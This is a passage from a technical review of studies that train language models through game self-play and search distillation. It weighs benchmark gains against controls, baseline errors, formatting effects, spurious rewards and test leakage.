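| Code | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 | – |

Stratagem scores 6.8 points higher than the new SPIRAL run in mathematics, 2.9 higher in general reasoning and 0.5 higher in code. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, 0.5 points is less than one problem, so almost all of the ten-point gain in code comes from playing the games rather than from the judge.

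Stratagem's average lead of 5.8 points across the eight tests is more than three standard errors, but two thirds of it comes from 11 problems on AIME and AMC. The lead also depends on which SPIRAL result Stratagem is compared with. The new SPIRAL run scored 4.8 points below the June result, which Stratagem beats by only 1.0 point. On MMLU-Pro, the most precise test, Stratagem scores 57.8 and the June model 57.7.

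It isn't clear why the new SPIRAL run did worse, but some setting probably differed. Both groups trained for 400 steps of 128 samples, yet Feng and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two A100 processors, while Liu and colleagues needed 25 hours on eight faster H100s.

Feng and colleagues also applied both methods to the instruction-following Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Stratagem scored higher than SPIRAL on all five tests, with leads ranging from 0.3 points on HumanEval to 7.5 on AMC. The paper gives no scores for the model before training, so these results don't show whether either method improved it.

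### Ablations of the two scores

When Feng and colleagues removed ψ and kept φ, the eight-test average fell from 43.3 to 40.8. The drop is about one and a half standard errors, and six problems on AIME and AMC account for most of it. They did not train a model with ψ but without φ, or one rewarded only by the judge.

They also varied β, and the run with β at 0.01 helps show how noisy the results are. At that setting, ψ changes each advantage by at most 0.01, so the result should closely match the run without ψ. The eight-test averages nearly match, at 40.7 and 40.8. But on MMLU-Pro, where the standard error is about half a point, the two models score 53.1 and 56.9. Two almost identical training runs can therefore differ by 3.8 points on this test, about as much as Stratagem's 3.9-point lead over the new SPIRAL run.

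The average score across the eight tests was 40.6 with β at 0.05, 41.7 at 0.1 and 38.9 at 0.3. The main results use 0.2, which scored best on these same tests, so those results are probably somewhat inflated.

### What the judge brings in

Unlike SPIRAL's reward, Stratagem's relies partly on existing knowledge of good mathematical reasoning, from people and a stronger model. Following a scoring prompt, GPT-4 judges whether the reasoning would apply to "other domains like mathematics and coding". The prompt's examples of high-scoring reasoning include enumerating cases, computing expected payoffs and citing Bayes' theorem. GPT-4's text never enters the training data, so its influence is weaker than in distillation, but its scores still steer the trained model towards the domains it is tested on.

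To address the concern that the scores reflect GPT-4's biases, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate about 200 of the games again. Agreement between pairs of judges, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.61 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The scores are therefore fairly reproducible, but this doesn't show that they measure transferable reasoning, because all three models followed the same prompt and apply similar standards for what good reasoning sounds like.

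Some of the paper's examples suggest that the judge may reward vocabulary. In the example of a low-scoring trace, a poker player holds the lowest card, faces a bet and folds because a bet usually indicates strength. Folding is correct. The example of a high-scoring trace lists a case worth −2 × 0.5 = −1 and a case worth +2 × 0.5 = +1, then selects the option with the higher expected utility. These look like the losing and winning outcomes of a single bet, which should be added together rather than compared. In another trace, which the paper praises as a formal calculation, the trained model holds a jack and compares an expected loss of zero for folding with a risk of two chips for calling, but folding actually loses one chip.

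Five annotators who did not know which model had written each trace also rated abstraction from 1 to 5. The starting model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24, Stratagem without ψ 3.82 and the full method 4.06. Ordinary self-play therefore made reasoning more abstract without a judge, although Feng and colleagues motivate their method by saying that ordinary self-play has no mechanism for doing so. The further rise with Stratagem shows that training on the judge's scores changed the style of reasoning those scores measure.

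A simple control would shuffle GPT-4's scores among games before training. Another would use the small model itself as the judge. If the gain remained with the small model as judge, GPT-4's superior knowledge could not be the cause.

### Turning a search into a lesson

Molfetta and colleagues take their training signal from game-tree search. For each of four board games (Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess), they train a small network called EfficientZero by self-play. It chooses a move by simulating 50 continuations, with more simulations for moves that look promising. Each move's share of the simulations determines its rank.

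In an invented Connect Four position, the search might spend 28 simulations on column d, 12 on column c and 10 on the rest. Column d is the chosen move and column c the main alternative. The search also estimates each move's value to the player. If column d is worth +0.30 and column c +0.10, the gap exceeds the 0.05 threshold, so the software writes a short text comparing the two moves and describing the opponent's likely reply. With a smaller gap, it normally describes only the chosen move. The text omits the counts and values, and the software checks that every move in the text is legal by replaying it.

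One fifth of the roughly 15,600 training examples are questions about the position instead, such as which moves are legal or what a square contains after a move.

The language model can learn from these texts by imitation, or by what Molfetta and colleagues call on-policy self-distillation. In the latter, the student sees only the position and writes its own answer. A frozen teacher reads the same answer but has also seen the search text. At each point in the answer, the teacher gives the next token *u* a probability *q*(*u*) and the student gives it *p*(*u*). Training reduces the gap between them, which the paper defines as

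Σᵤ *q*(*u*) log(*q*(*u*)/*p*(*u*)).

If the teacher gives "column d" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.3, the update raises the student's probability. The student thus receives guidance on every token it writes, whereas in SPIRAL it receives one number per game. (The tuning tables list a blended version of this measure for the main experiments. The formula by itself made training collapse, with a mathematics score of 4.0.)

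### Results on four model settings

Qwen3-8B can answer fairly directly or write long reasoning first, a mode called thinking. Molfetta and colleagues trained it in both modes. As a control, they also replaced the search with a rule bot, a program that follows fixed rules of thumb, and kept self-distillation unchanged. The table shows averages over the same six mathematics tests that SPIRAL used.

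| Model | Start | Search, imitation | Rule bot, self-distillation | Search, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gains 12.5 points with the full method, but the rule bot already provides 9.8 of them. The 2.7 points that search adds are about two standard errors, and each model was trained only once. The search texts also explain little. One example states that column 4 is preferable to the tempting column 7 and that the opponent's reply doesn't end the game, but gives no reason for the preference.

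On 15 games outside the training set, Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the rule-bot version. One of these games is a small version of Othello, which closely resembles a training game. The win rates for this model are all multiples of 5 per cent, as 20 matches would produce. If there were 20, the model went from three wins to nine and the rule-bot version won seven, and a two-win gap is weak evidence about the value of search.

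Transfer to mathematics was weak everywhere else. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.1 points in mathematics, although its win rate on the unseen games rose from 53.7 to 62.7 per cent. Imitation in this mode cut its share of legal moves from 100 to 31 per cent but left its mathematics score intact, so play can improve or worsen with little change in mathematics. A high starting score may explain why this model made so little progress in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 19.5 and ended at 19.2.

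With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points, and the rule bot accounts for 2.7 of them. The gain may have little to do with games, because the teacher runs with thinking on and the student with thinking off. The student may therefore pick up some of the teacher's more careful way of working from almost any text.

### Training signal and game type compared

Feng and colleagues also trained a model on each game alone, so those results can be compared with the June 2025 SPIRAL results on the same eight tests.

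| Training games | Result only (SPIRAL) | Result and judge (Stratagem) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 40.7 | −0.6 |
| Kuhn poker | 41.4 | 42.0 | +0.6 |
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.4 | +0.4 |
| All three | 42.3 | 43.3 | +1.0 |

The single games differ by 1.4 points under one training signal and 1.5 under the other. Adding the judge changes a score by 0.35 points on average. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so neither the choice of game nor the judge has a detectable effect here. The comparison uses results from two laboratories, but the alternative is a single SPIRAL run that fell well short of the published result.

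The search experiments give clearer evidence that the signal can matter. Self-distillation beats imitation of the same search records by 6.3 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 4.6 on Qwen3-8B with thinking off. Both margins are larger than any gap between single games in the table. In the other two settings, self-distillation is slightly worse than imitation. Tuning also matters, since replacing the frozen teacher with a slowly updated one and adjusting a few other settings raised the mathematics average from 31.9 to 36.6 in a separate series of runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. In experiments by Li and colleagues, CRAB, which changes only the advantage baseline, added about 2 points over SPIRAL's baseline.

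The 12.5-point gain from search distillation can't be compared directly with the gains in SPIRAL or Stratagem, because the starting scores differ. On the same six tests, Qwen3-4B-Base starts at 24.1 in Molfetta and colleagues' evaluation, 31.1 in Feng and colleagues' and 32.4 in SPIRAL's revised version. The untrained model is the same in all three, so the prompts and scoring must account for nearly all of the difference. Search distillation has a larger reported gain than Stratagem, but its final score is lower, at 36.6 compared with 41.8.

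Changing the games used in search distillation also raised the mathematics average. A collection of 50 environments, made from five games and nine rule variants of each, brought it to 39.2. That is 2.6 points above the original result, about the same gain as search gave over the rule bot. The two collections don't share all their base games, so the variants may not account for the whole gain.

Both methods use only competitive games, so their results can't show whether a better signal would matter more or less than adding a teammate. The signal's effect may also depend on the game, because Yuan and colleagues found that giving every turn the same credit hurt their tic-tac-toe specialist most. To compare the two effects directly, researchers could train on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Hanabi with two signals each, and repeat every combination with several seeds.

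## Other explanations for the gains

A model's test scores can rise after it plays games even if it reasons no better than before. Its starting score may have been measured too low, or the games may have taught it only to finish its answers and put them where a grader looks. Training may also have drawn out abilities it already had, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Some of these effects would raise the score by the same amount whichever game the model played, so they would weaken the case for self-play without changing which game works best.

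### An understated starting score

In a 2025 online critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's starting scores with those that the models' developers or independent evaluators had published. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model does when properly tested.

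Chandak and colleagues suggest several reasons a model may score too low before training. The grader may miss an answer in an unexpected format, or a length limit may cut the answer off. The temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, may not suit the model. The prompt may also lack worked examples, which are easy to add and show a base model what an answer should look like. If fixing these problems raises the score as much as training does, the training may have taught the model only to handle the test conditions, not to reason better.

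The critique compares published numbers without re-testing the trained models. Better settings might raise those models' scores too, so the gains are uncertain but not disproven.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models under the same settings. Changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. They also found that base models trained with reinforcement learning often scored lower than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. SPIRAL fits this pattern. Its three-game model scores 78.2 on MATH500, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured 87.6 for Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba itself trained from the same base model.

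Neither group examined SPIRAL. The 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list are all derived from Qwen2.5, and none trained on games. Liu and colleagues partly followed the test settings of *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), one of the seven papers in the critique.

SPIRAL's two versions show that the problem applies to it too. In June 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B-Base scored 65.8 on MATH500 before training. The revised version reports 73.4, and this change accounts for the whole rise in the average starting score from 33.1 to 34.0. The MATH500 score probably rose because the starting model is now given worked examples, as in Alibaba's own tests, while the trained models are still given none.

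The correction removes most of the gain on this test. The June three-game model scored 74.2, 0.8 points above the new starting score. In the revised table, the tic-tac-toe and negotiation specialists both score 75.6 and the poker specialist 76.4. These scores are 2 to 3 points above the new starting score, compared with 10 to 11 points above the old one.

Published scores for the same untrained model differ widely on other tests too. The table adds figures from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's account of the model, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of training by imitation.

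| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | 70.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 | 35.5 |
| SPIRAL, revised version | 73.4 | 9.6 | 30.6 | 47.2 |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | – | – | 36.9 | 50.6 |
| After SPIRAL's three games | 78.2 | 19.7 | 40.1 | 58.5 |

(Alibaba's report calls the third test simply GPQA, but 36.87 per cent is exactly 73 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond.)

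The untrained model's scores on GPQA-Diamond vary by 22 points, more than twice SPIRAL's gain. Measured from Alibaba's score for the untrained model, the three-game model's gain falls from 9.5 points to 3.2, which is within the margin of error, and the three specialists gain almost nothing. On MMLU-Pro, the same comparison still gives the three-game model a gain of 7.9 points, far more than chance would produce. Using Alibaba's scores for both tests lowers its average gain across all eight tests from 10.5 points to 9.3. Much of the remaining gain comes from AIME, AMC and Minerva Math, for which no comparable official scores are available here.

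A wrong starting score cannot change the ranking of games that began from the same model. If games *g* and *h* lead to scores *S*_g and *S*_h from a starting score *S*₀, then

(*S*_g − *S*₀) − (*S*_h − *S*₀) = *S*_g − *S*_h,

and *S*₀ drops out. But a higher *S*₀ makes the difference between games a larger share of what remains. Poker's 0.8-point lead over tic-tac-toe on MATH500 is 8 per cent of the poker specialist's gain over the old starting score and 27 per cent of its gain over the new one.

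The starting point does matter when it differs between the models being compared. Before self-play in GameSmith, the model trained to imitate play in the invented games already won 39.7 per cent of its games against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while the model trained to imitate play in SPIRAL's games won 26.7 per cent. After self-play, the figures were 42.5 and 33.5 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the final ranking in play came from the imitation stage.

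### Learning to finish and format an answer

A base model continues text and does not reliably stop when it has answered. It may solve a problem, then start writing another and hit the length limit. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* shows signs of this in Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote answers more than ten times as long on GPQA-Diamond as on MATH500. The model scored 14.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, well below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, probably because the grader found no answer in many of the responses.

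Games can correct this. A player who never states a move, or states it in the wrong form, loses, so training favours replies that end with a decision. Games and mathematics tests may even share the same answer format. When SPIRAL's model stopped reasoning, it wrote moves such as "bet" inside a box command, the typesetting code where mathematics graders commonly look for the final answer.

Liu and colleagues' records suggest that this was a large part of early learning. Before training, the model wrote 4,061 tokens per move on average, with a limit of 8,192. After 128 updates, it wrote 1,609. If the replies that finished were already about that long and the others ran to the limit, 37 per cent of the replies never finished. (These counts are hard to square with the 2,000 characters that Liu and colleagues give for early traces elsewhere, so the estimate is rough.)

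If the same share of test answers had been unfinished, finishing them could have multiplied the score by up to 1/0.63, or about 1.6. SPIRAL's average score rose by a factor of only 1.3, so finishing more answers could explain the whole average gain. But the worked examples given to the starting model should already have prevented many such failures, and the score on AIME 2024 doubled, which is more than the estimated maximum of 1.6.

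The strongest signs of a formatting effect are on the multiple-choice tests. Octothinker-8B-Base started at 22.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, no better than guessing. Its gains on that test and on MMLU-Pro, where it rose 18.5 points, make up almost half of its total gain from SPIRAL.

After training on poker against Gemini, the model averaged slightly lower on eight tests than before, but its MMLU-Pro score rose from 47.2 to 55.5, about four fifths of the gain from self-play on the same game. Its AMC score fell from 42.4 to 29.8. A model can therefore learn something from poker that helps with MMLU-Pro but not with mathematics, and a plausible candidate is how to handle multiple-choice questions. This model must also have learned to submit valid moves, since it beat Gemini in most games, so that skill is not enough to improve mathematics.

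Wu, Wang and colleagues (*Mirage or Method?*, 2025) tested the effect of formatting more directly, although with mathematics problems instead of games. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for giving answers in the required form, whether or not the answers were correct. Its average on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 rose by 11.9 points, about half of the 24.2 it gained when they rewarded correct answers. They tested the starting model without worked examples, which may have understated its score and inflated both gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, lost 0.9 points with the format reward.

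Controls described earlier also limit how much of the gains formatting can explain. Training on Snake with random moves marked as correct kept the formatting reward but did not improve visual mathematics. GameSmith's moves-without-reasoning control shows how much harm a bad answering habit can do, and its non-game control shows that models can learn good ones without games.

Writing longer answers is not enough to improve reasoning either. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Qwen3-4B scored 31.6 per cent on SuperGPQA, a large collection of graduate-level questions, when it answered directly. With its thinking mode on, it wrote more than three times as much and scored 31.7 per cent. Trained versions of the base model scored 34.3 and 35.1 per cent with answers about as long as the direct ones.

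If every game fully taught the formatting habit, the games would produce similar gains, which would explain why the three SPIRAL specialists finish within a point of one another on MMLU-Pro. The ranking could change if one game taught the habit less well, for instance because each match has fewer moves to practise on. In MARSHAL, the SPIRAL baseline has a slightly higher average than the tic-tac-toe specialist, but the order reverses without AQUA-RAT, the test with the apparent formatting problem. Reporting how many answers each specialist leaves unfinished or unreadable would show how often formatting fails.

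### Drawing out abilities already present

Training may also make a model use an ability more often without improving it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) present evidence for this in *Spurious Rewards*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

Part of this gain may be an artefact of a low starting score. The starting score was about 49 per cent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 per cent for the same model with better settings. If those settings left the trained models' scores unchanged, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct ones about 14.

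Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a feature of GRPO that limits how far one batch of data can change the model. With a limit of 0.2, the algorithm stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by 20 per cent in that direction. A probability of 0.9 can never grow by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 1, so for such a token the limit blocks only some of the downward changes. Random rewards would otherwise raise and lower probabilities equally, so the limit makes the model more likely to write what it already tends to write.

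One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math models is reasoning by writing code without running it. Its frequency rose from 65 to over 90 per cent when the models were trained with random or other uninformative rewards. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from such rewards.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. SPIRAL could still have this bias, even though Liu and colleagues describe its algorithm as REINFORCE. Their settings include a limit of 0.2 and two passes over each batch, and the limit can take effect on the second pass.

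Wu and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, asked when uninformative rewards help. Their answer is that the model must already be good at the task. They measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With two correct answers in eight attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 per cent, although the average score is only 25.

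The table shows score changes in points. Mathematics is the average of the three tests above. Operation is a set of puzzles that both models can often solve given several attempts. They solve BIG-Bench Hard problems less often this way, so it is less familiar to them by this measure.

| Model and reward | Mathematics | Operation | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | +24.2 | +55.2 | +17.5 |
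| Qwen2.5-7B, random | +12.7 | +26.4 | −12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers | +10.6 | +33.6 | −14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct answers | +4.8 | +15.6 | +10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random | −1.5 | +8.8 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrong answers | −2.9 | +9.6 | −8.4 |

Random rewards help Llama on Operation and hurt Qwen on BIG-Bench Hard, so the model family does not fully explain the results. Familiarity with the task does not fully explain them either, because rewarding wrong answers lowered both models' scores on a set of counterfactual questions that Wu and colleagues class as familiar.

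In SPIRAL too, the model family explains little of the difference in gains. Octothinker-8B-Base, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, gained almost as much as the Qwen3 base models, while DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B gained no more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Base models gained most in both families, as we would expect if games bring out abilities that further training has usually already brought out in the other models.

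Liu and colleagues reply that a random opponent also gives random rewards, and that training against one collapsed. This is a weak control, because a coin flip would reward half of the replies, whereas a model that rarely completes a valid game gets hardly any reward. The experiments with fixed language-model opponents are better evidence. They used the same game and starting model, but mathematics performance got worse, so not every reward is enough to bring out the model's latent ability.

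The missing control is self-play in which a coin flip replaces the result of each game. The closest experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on Snake with random labels and produced almost no gain, even though random rewards had improved mathematics performance in the same model family.

Liu and colleagues average 32 attempts per problem on AIME and AMC, so they could also calculate pass@32 for most of their models, probably from data they already have. If the starting model and the three-game model solve the same problems at least once in 32 attempts, training on the games mostly made correct answers more frequent. If the specialists solve problems that the starting model never solves, and the specialist for each game solves different ones, that would support the idea that games teach separate skills.

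If every game drew out the same habit the model already had, such as working through cases, all games would improve reasoning about equally. The gains would differ if poker drew out one habit and tic-tac-toe another. The choice of game would then matter in practice, even though neither game had taught the model anything new.

### Leaked test questions

Many mathematics tests have been online for years, so models may have seen the questions in their original training data. Wu and colleagues checked for this by showing models the first 60 per cent of each question and asking them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21 per cent of MATH500 questions and 34 per cent of those from AMC 2023. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 4 per cent and zero. Neither model completed any of the Operation puzzles, yet random rewards helped both models on them. Wu and colleagues therefore reject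 leakage as the general explanation for gains from random rewards.

These checks covered Qwen2.5, not the Qwen3 models used in SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith. Games contain no test questions, so playing them cannot add to a leak. Training on games could still help a model benefit from an existing leak, for example by helping it state a memorised answer that it would otherwise bury in a long reply.

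The AIME 2025 contest offers a partial check because it took place only about two months before Alibaba released Qwen3, which left less time for its problems to leak. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that many models trained with reinforcement learning did much worse on it than on older tests. The gains in SPIRAL appear on both contests. The three-game model improved by 10.1 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025, the poker specialist by 8.6 and 9.4, and the negotiation specialist by 2.1 and 4.0. With 30 problems in each contest, the differences between the two years mean little, but nothing here suggests that the gains depend on the older contest.

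All the specialists in a study start from the same model, so they share whatever it has memorised. A leak should therefore affect them about equally, unless training on one game brings out memorised answers more than training on another.

A test can also fail to separate good methods even when none of its questions have leaked. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) found that training on a benchmark's practice questions gave nearly the same score as training on the test questions themselves, which leaves little room for the test to show that one method is better. This applies more to SPIRAL's mathematics-trained model than to the game-trained ones, whose training on games included no mathematics problems.

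### Unequal answer budgets

A trained model may also look better because it is allowed more attempts or longer answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares published results with tests under matched conditions, where several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. For example, STILL-3-1.5B scored 7.9 points below its reported 39.3 on AIME 2024 in the matched test.

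In SPIRAL, the unequal numbers of attempts make the ranking of games less certain, but they do not favour any game. Averaging 32 attempts does not raise a score the way picking the best of 32 would.

Tu and colleagues also describe attempt inflation, in which a trained model answers questions it would previously have left blank. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1, which had reinforcement learning for reasoning, left 81. On multiple-choice tests, even blind guesses earn points. Guessing alone would explain SPIRAL's 9.5-point gain on GPQA-Diamond only if the model had left 38 per cent of the questions blank before training and guessed on all of them afterwards. The same share of guesses on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, would account for only about 4 points of the 11.3-point gain.

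Answer length is the budget most likely to affect the ranking of games. In SPIRAL, the model's replies grew from 1,609 tokens per move at update 128 to 2,032 at update 400. If training on poker makes a model write longer mathematics solutions than training on negotiation does, the extra text could explain part of poker's lead. Liu and colleagues do not report the length of each specialist's test answers. Testing every specialist at several length limits, from very short to generous, would show whether poker keeps its lead when all of them have the same limit.
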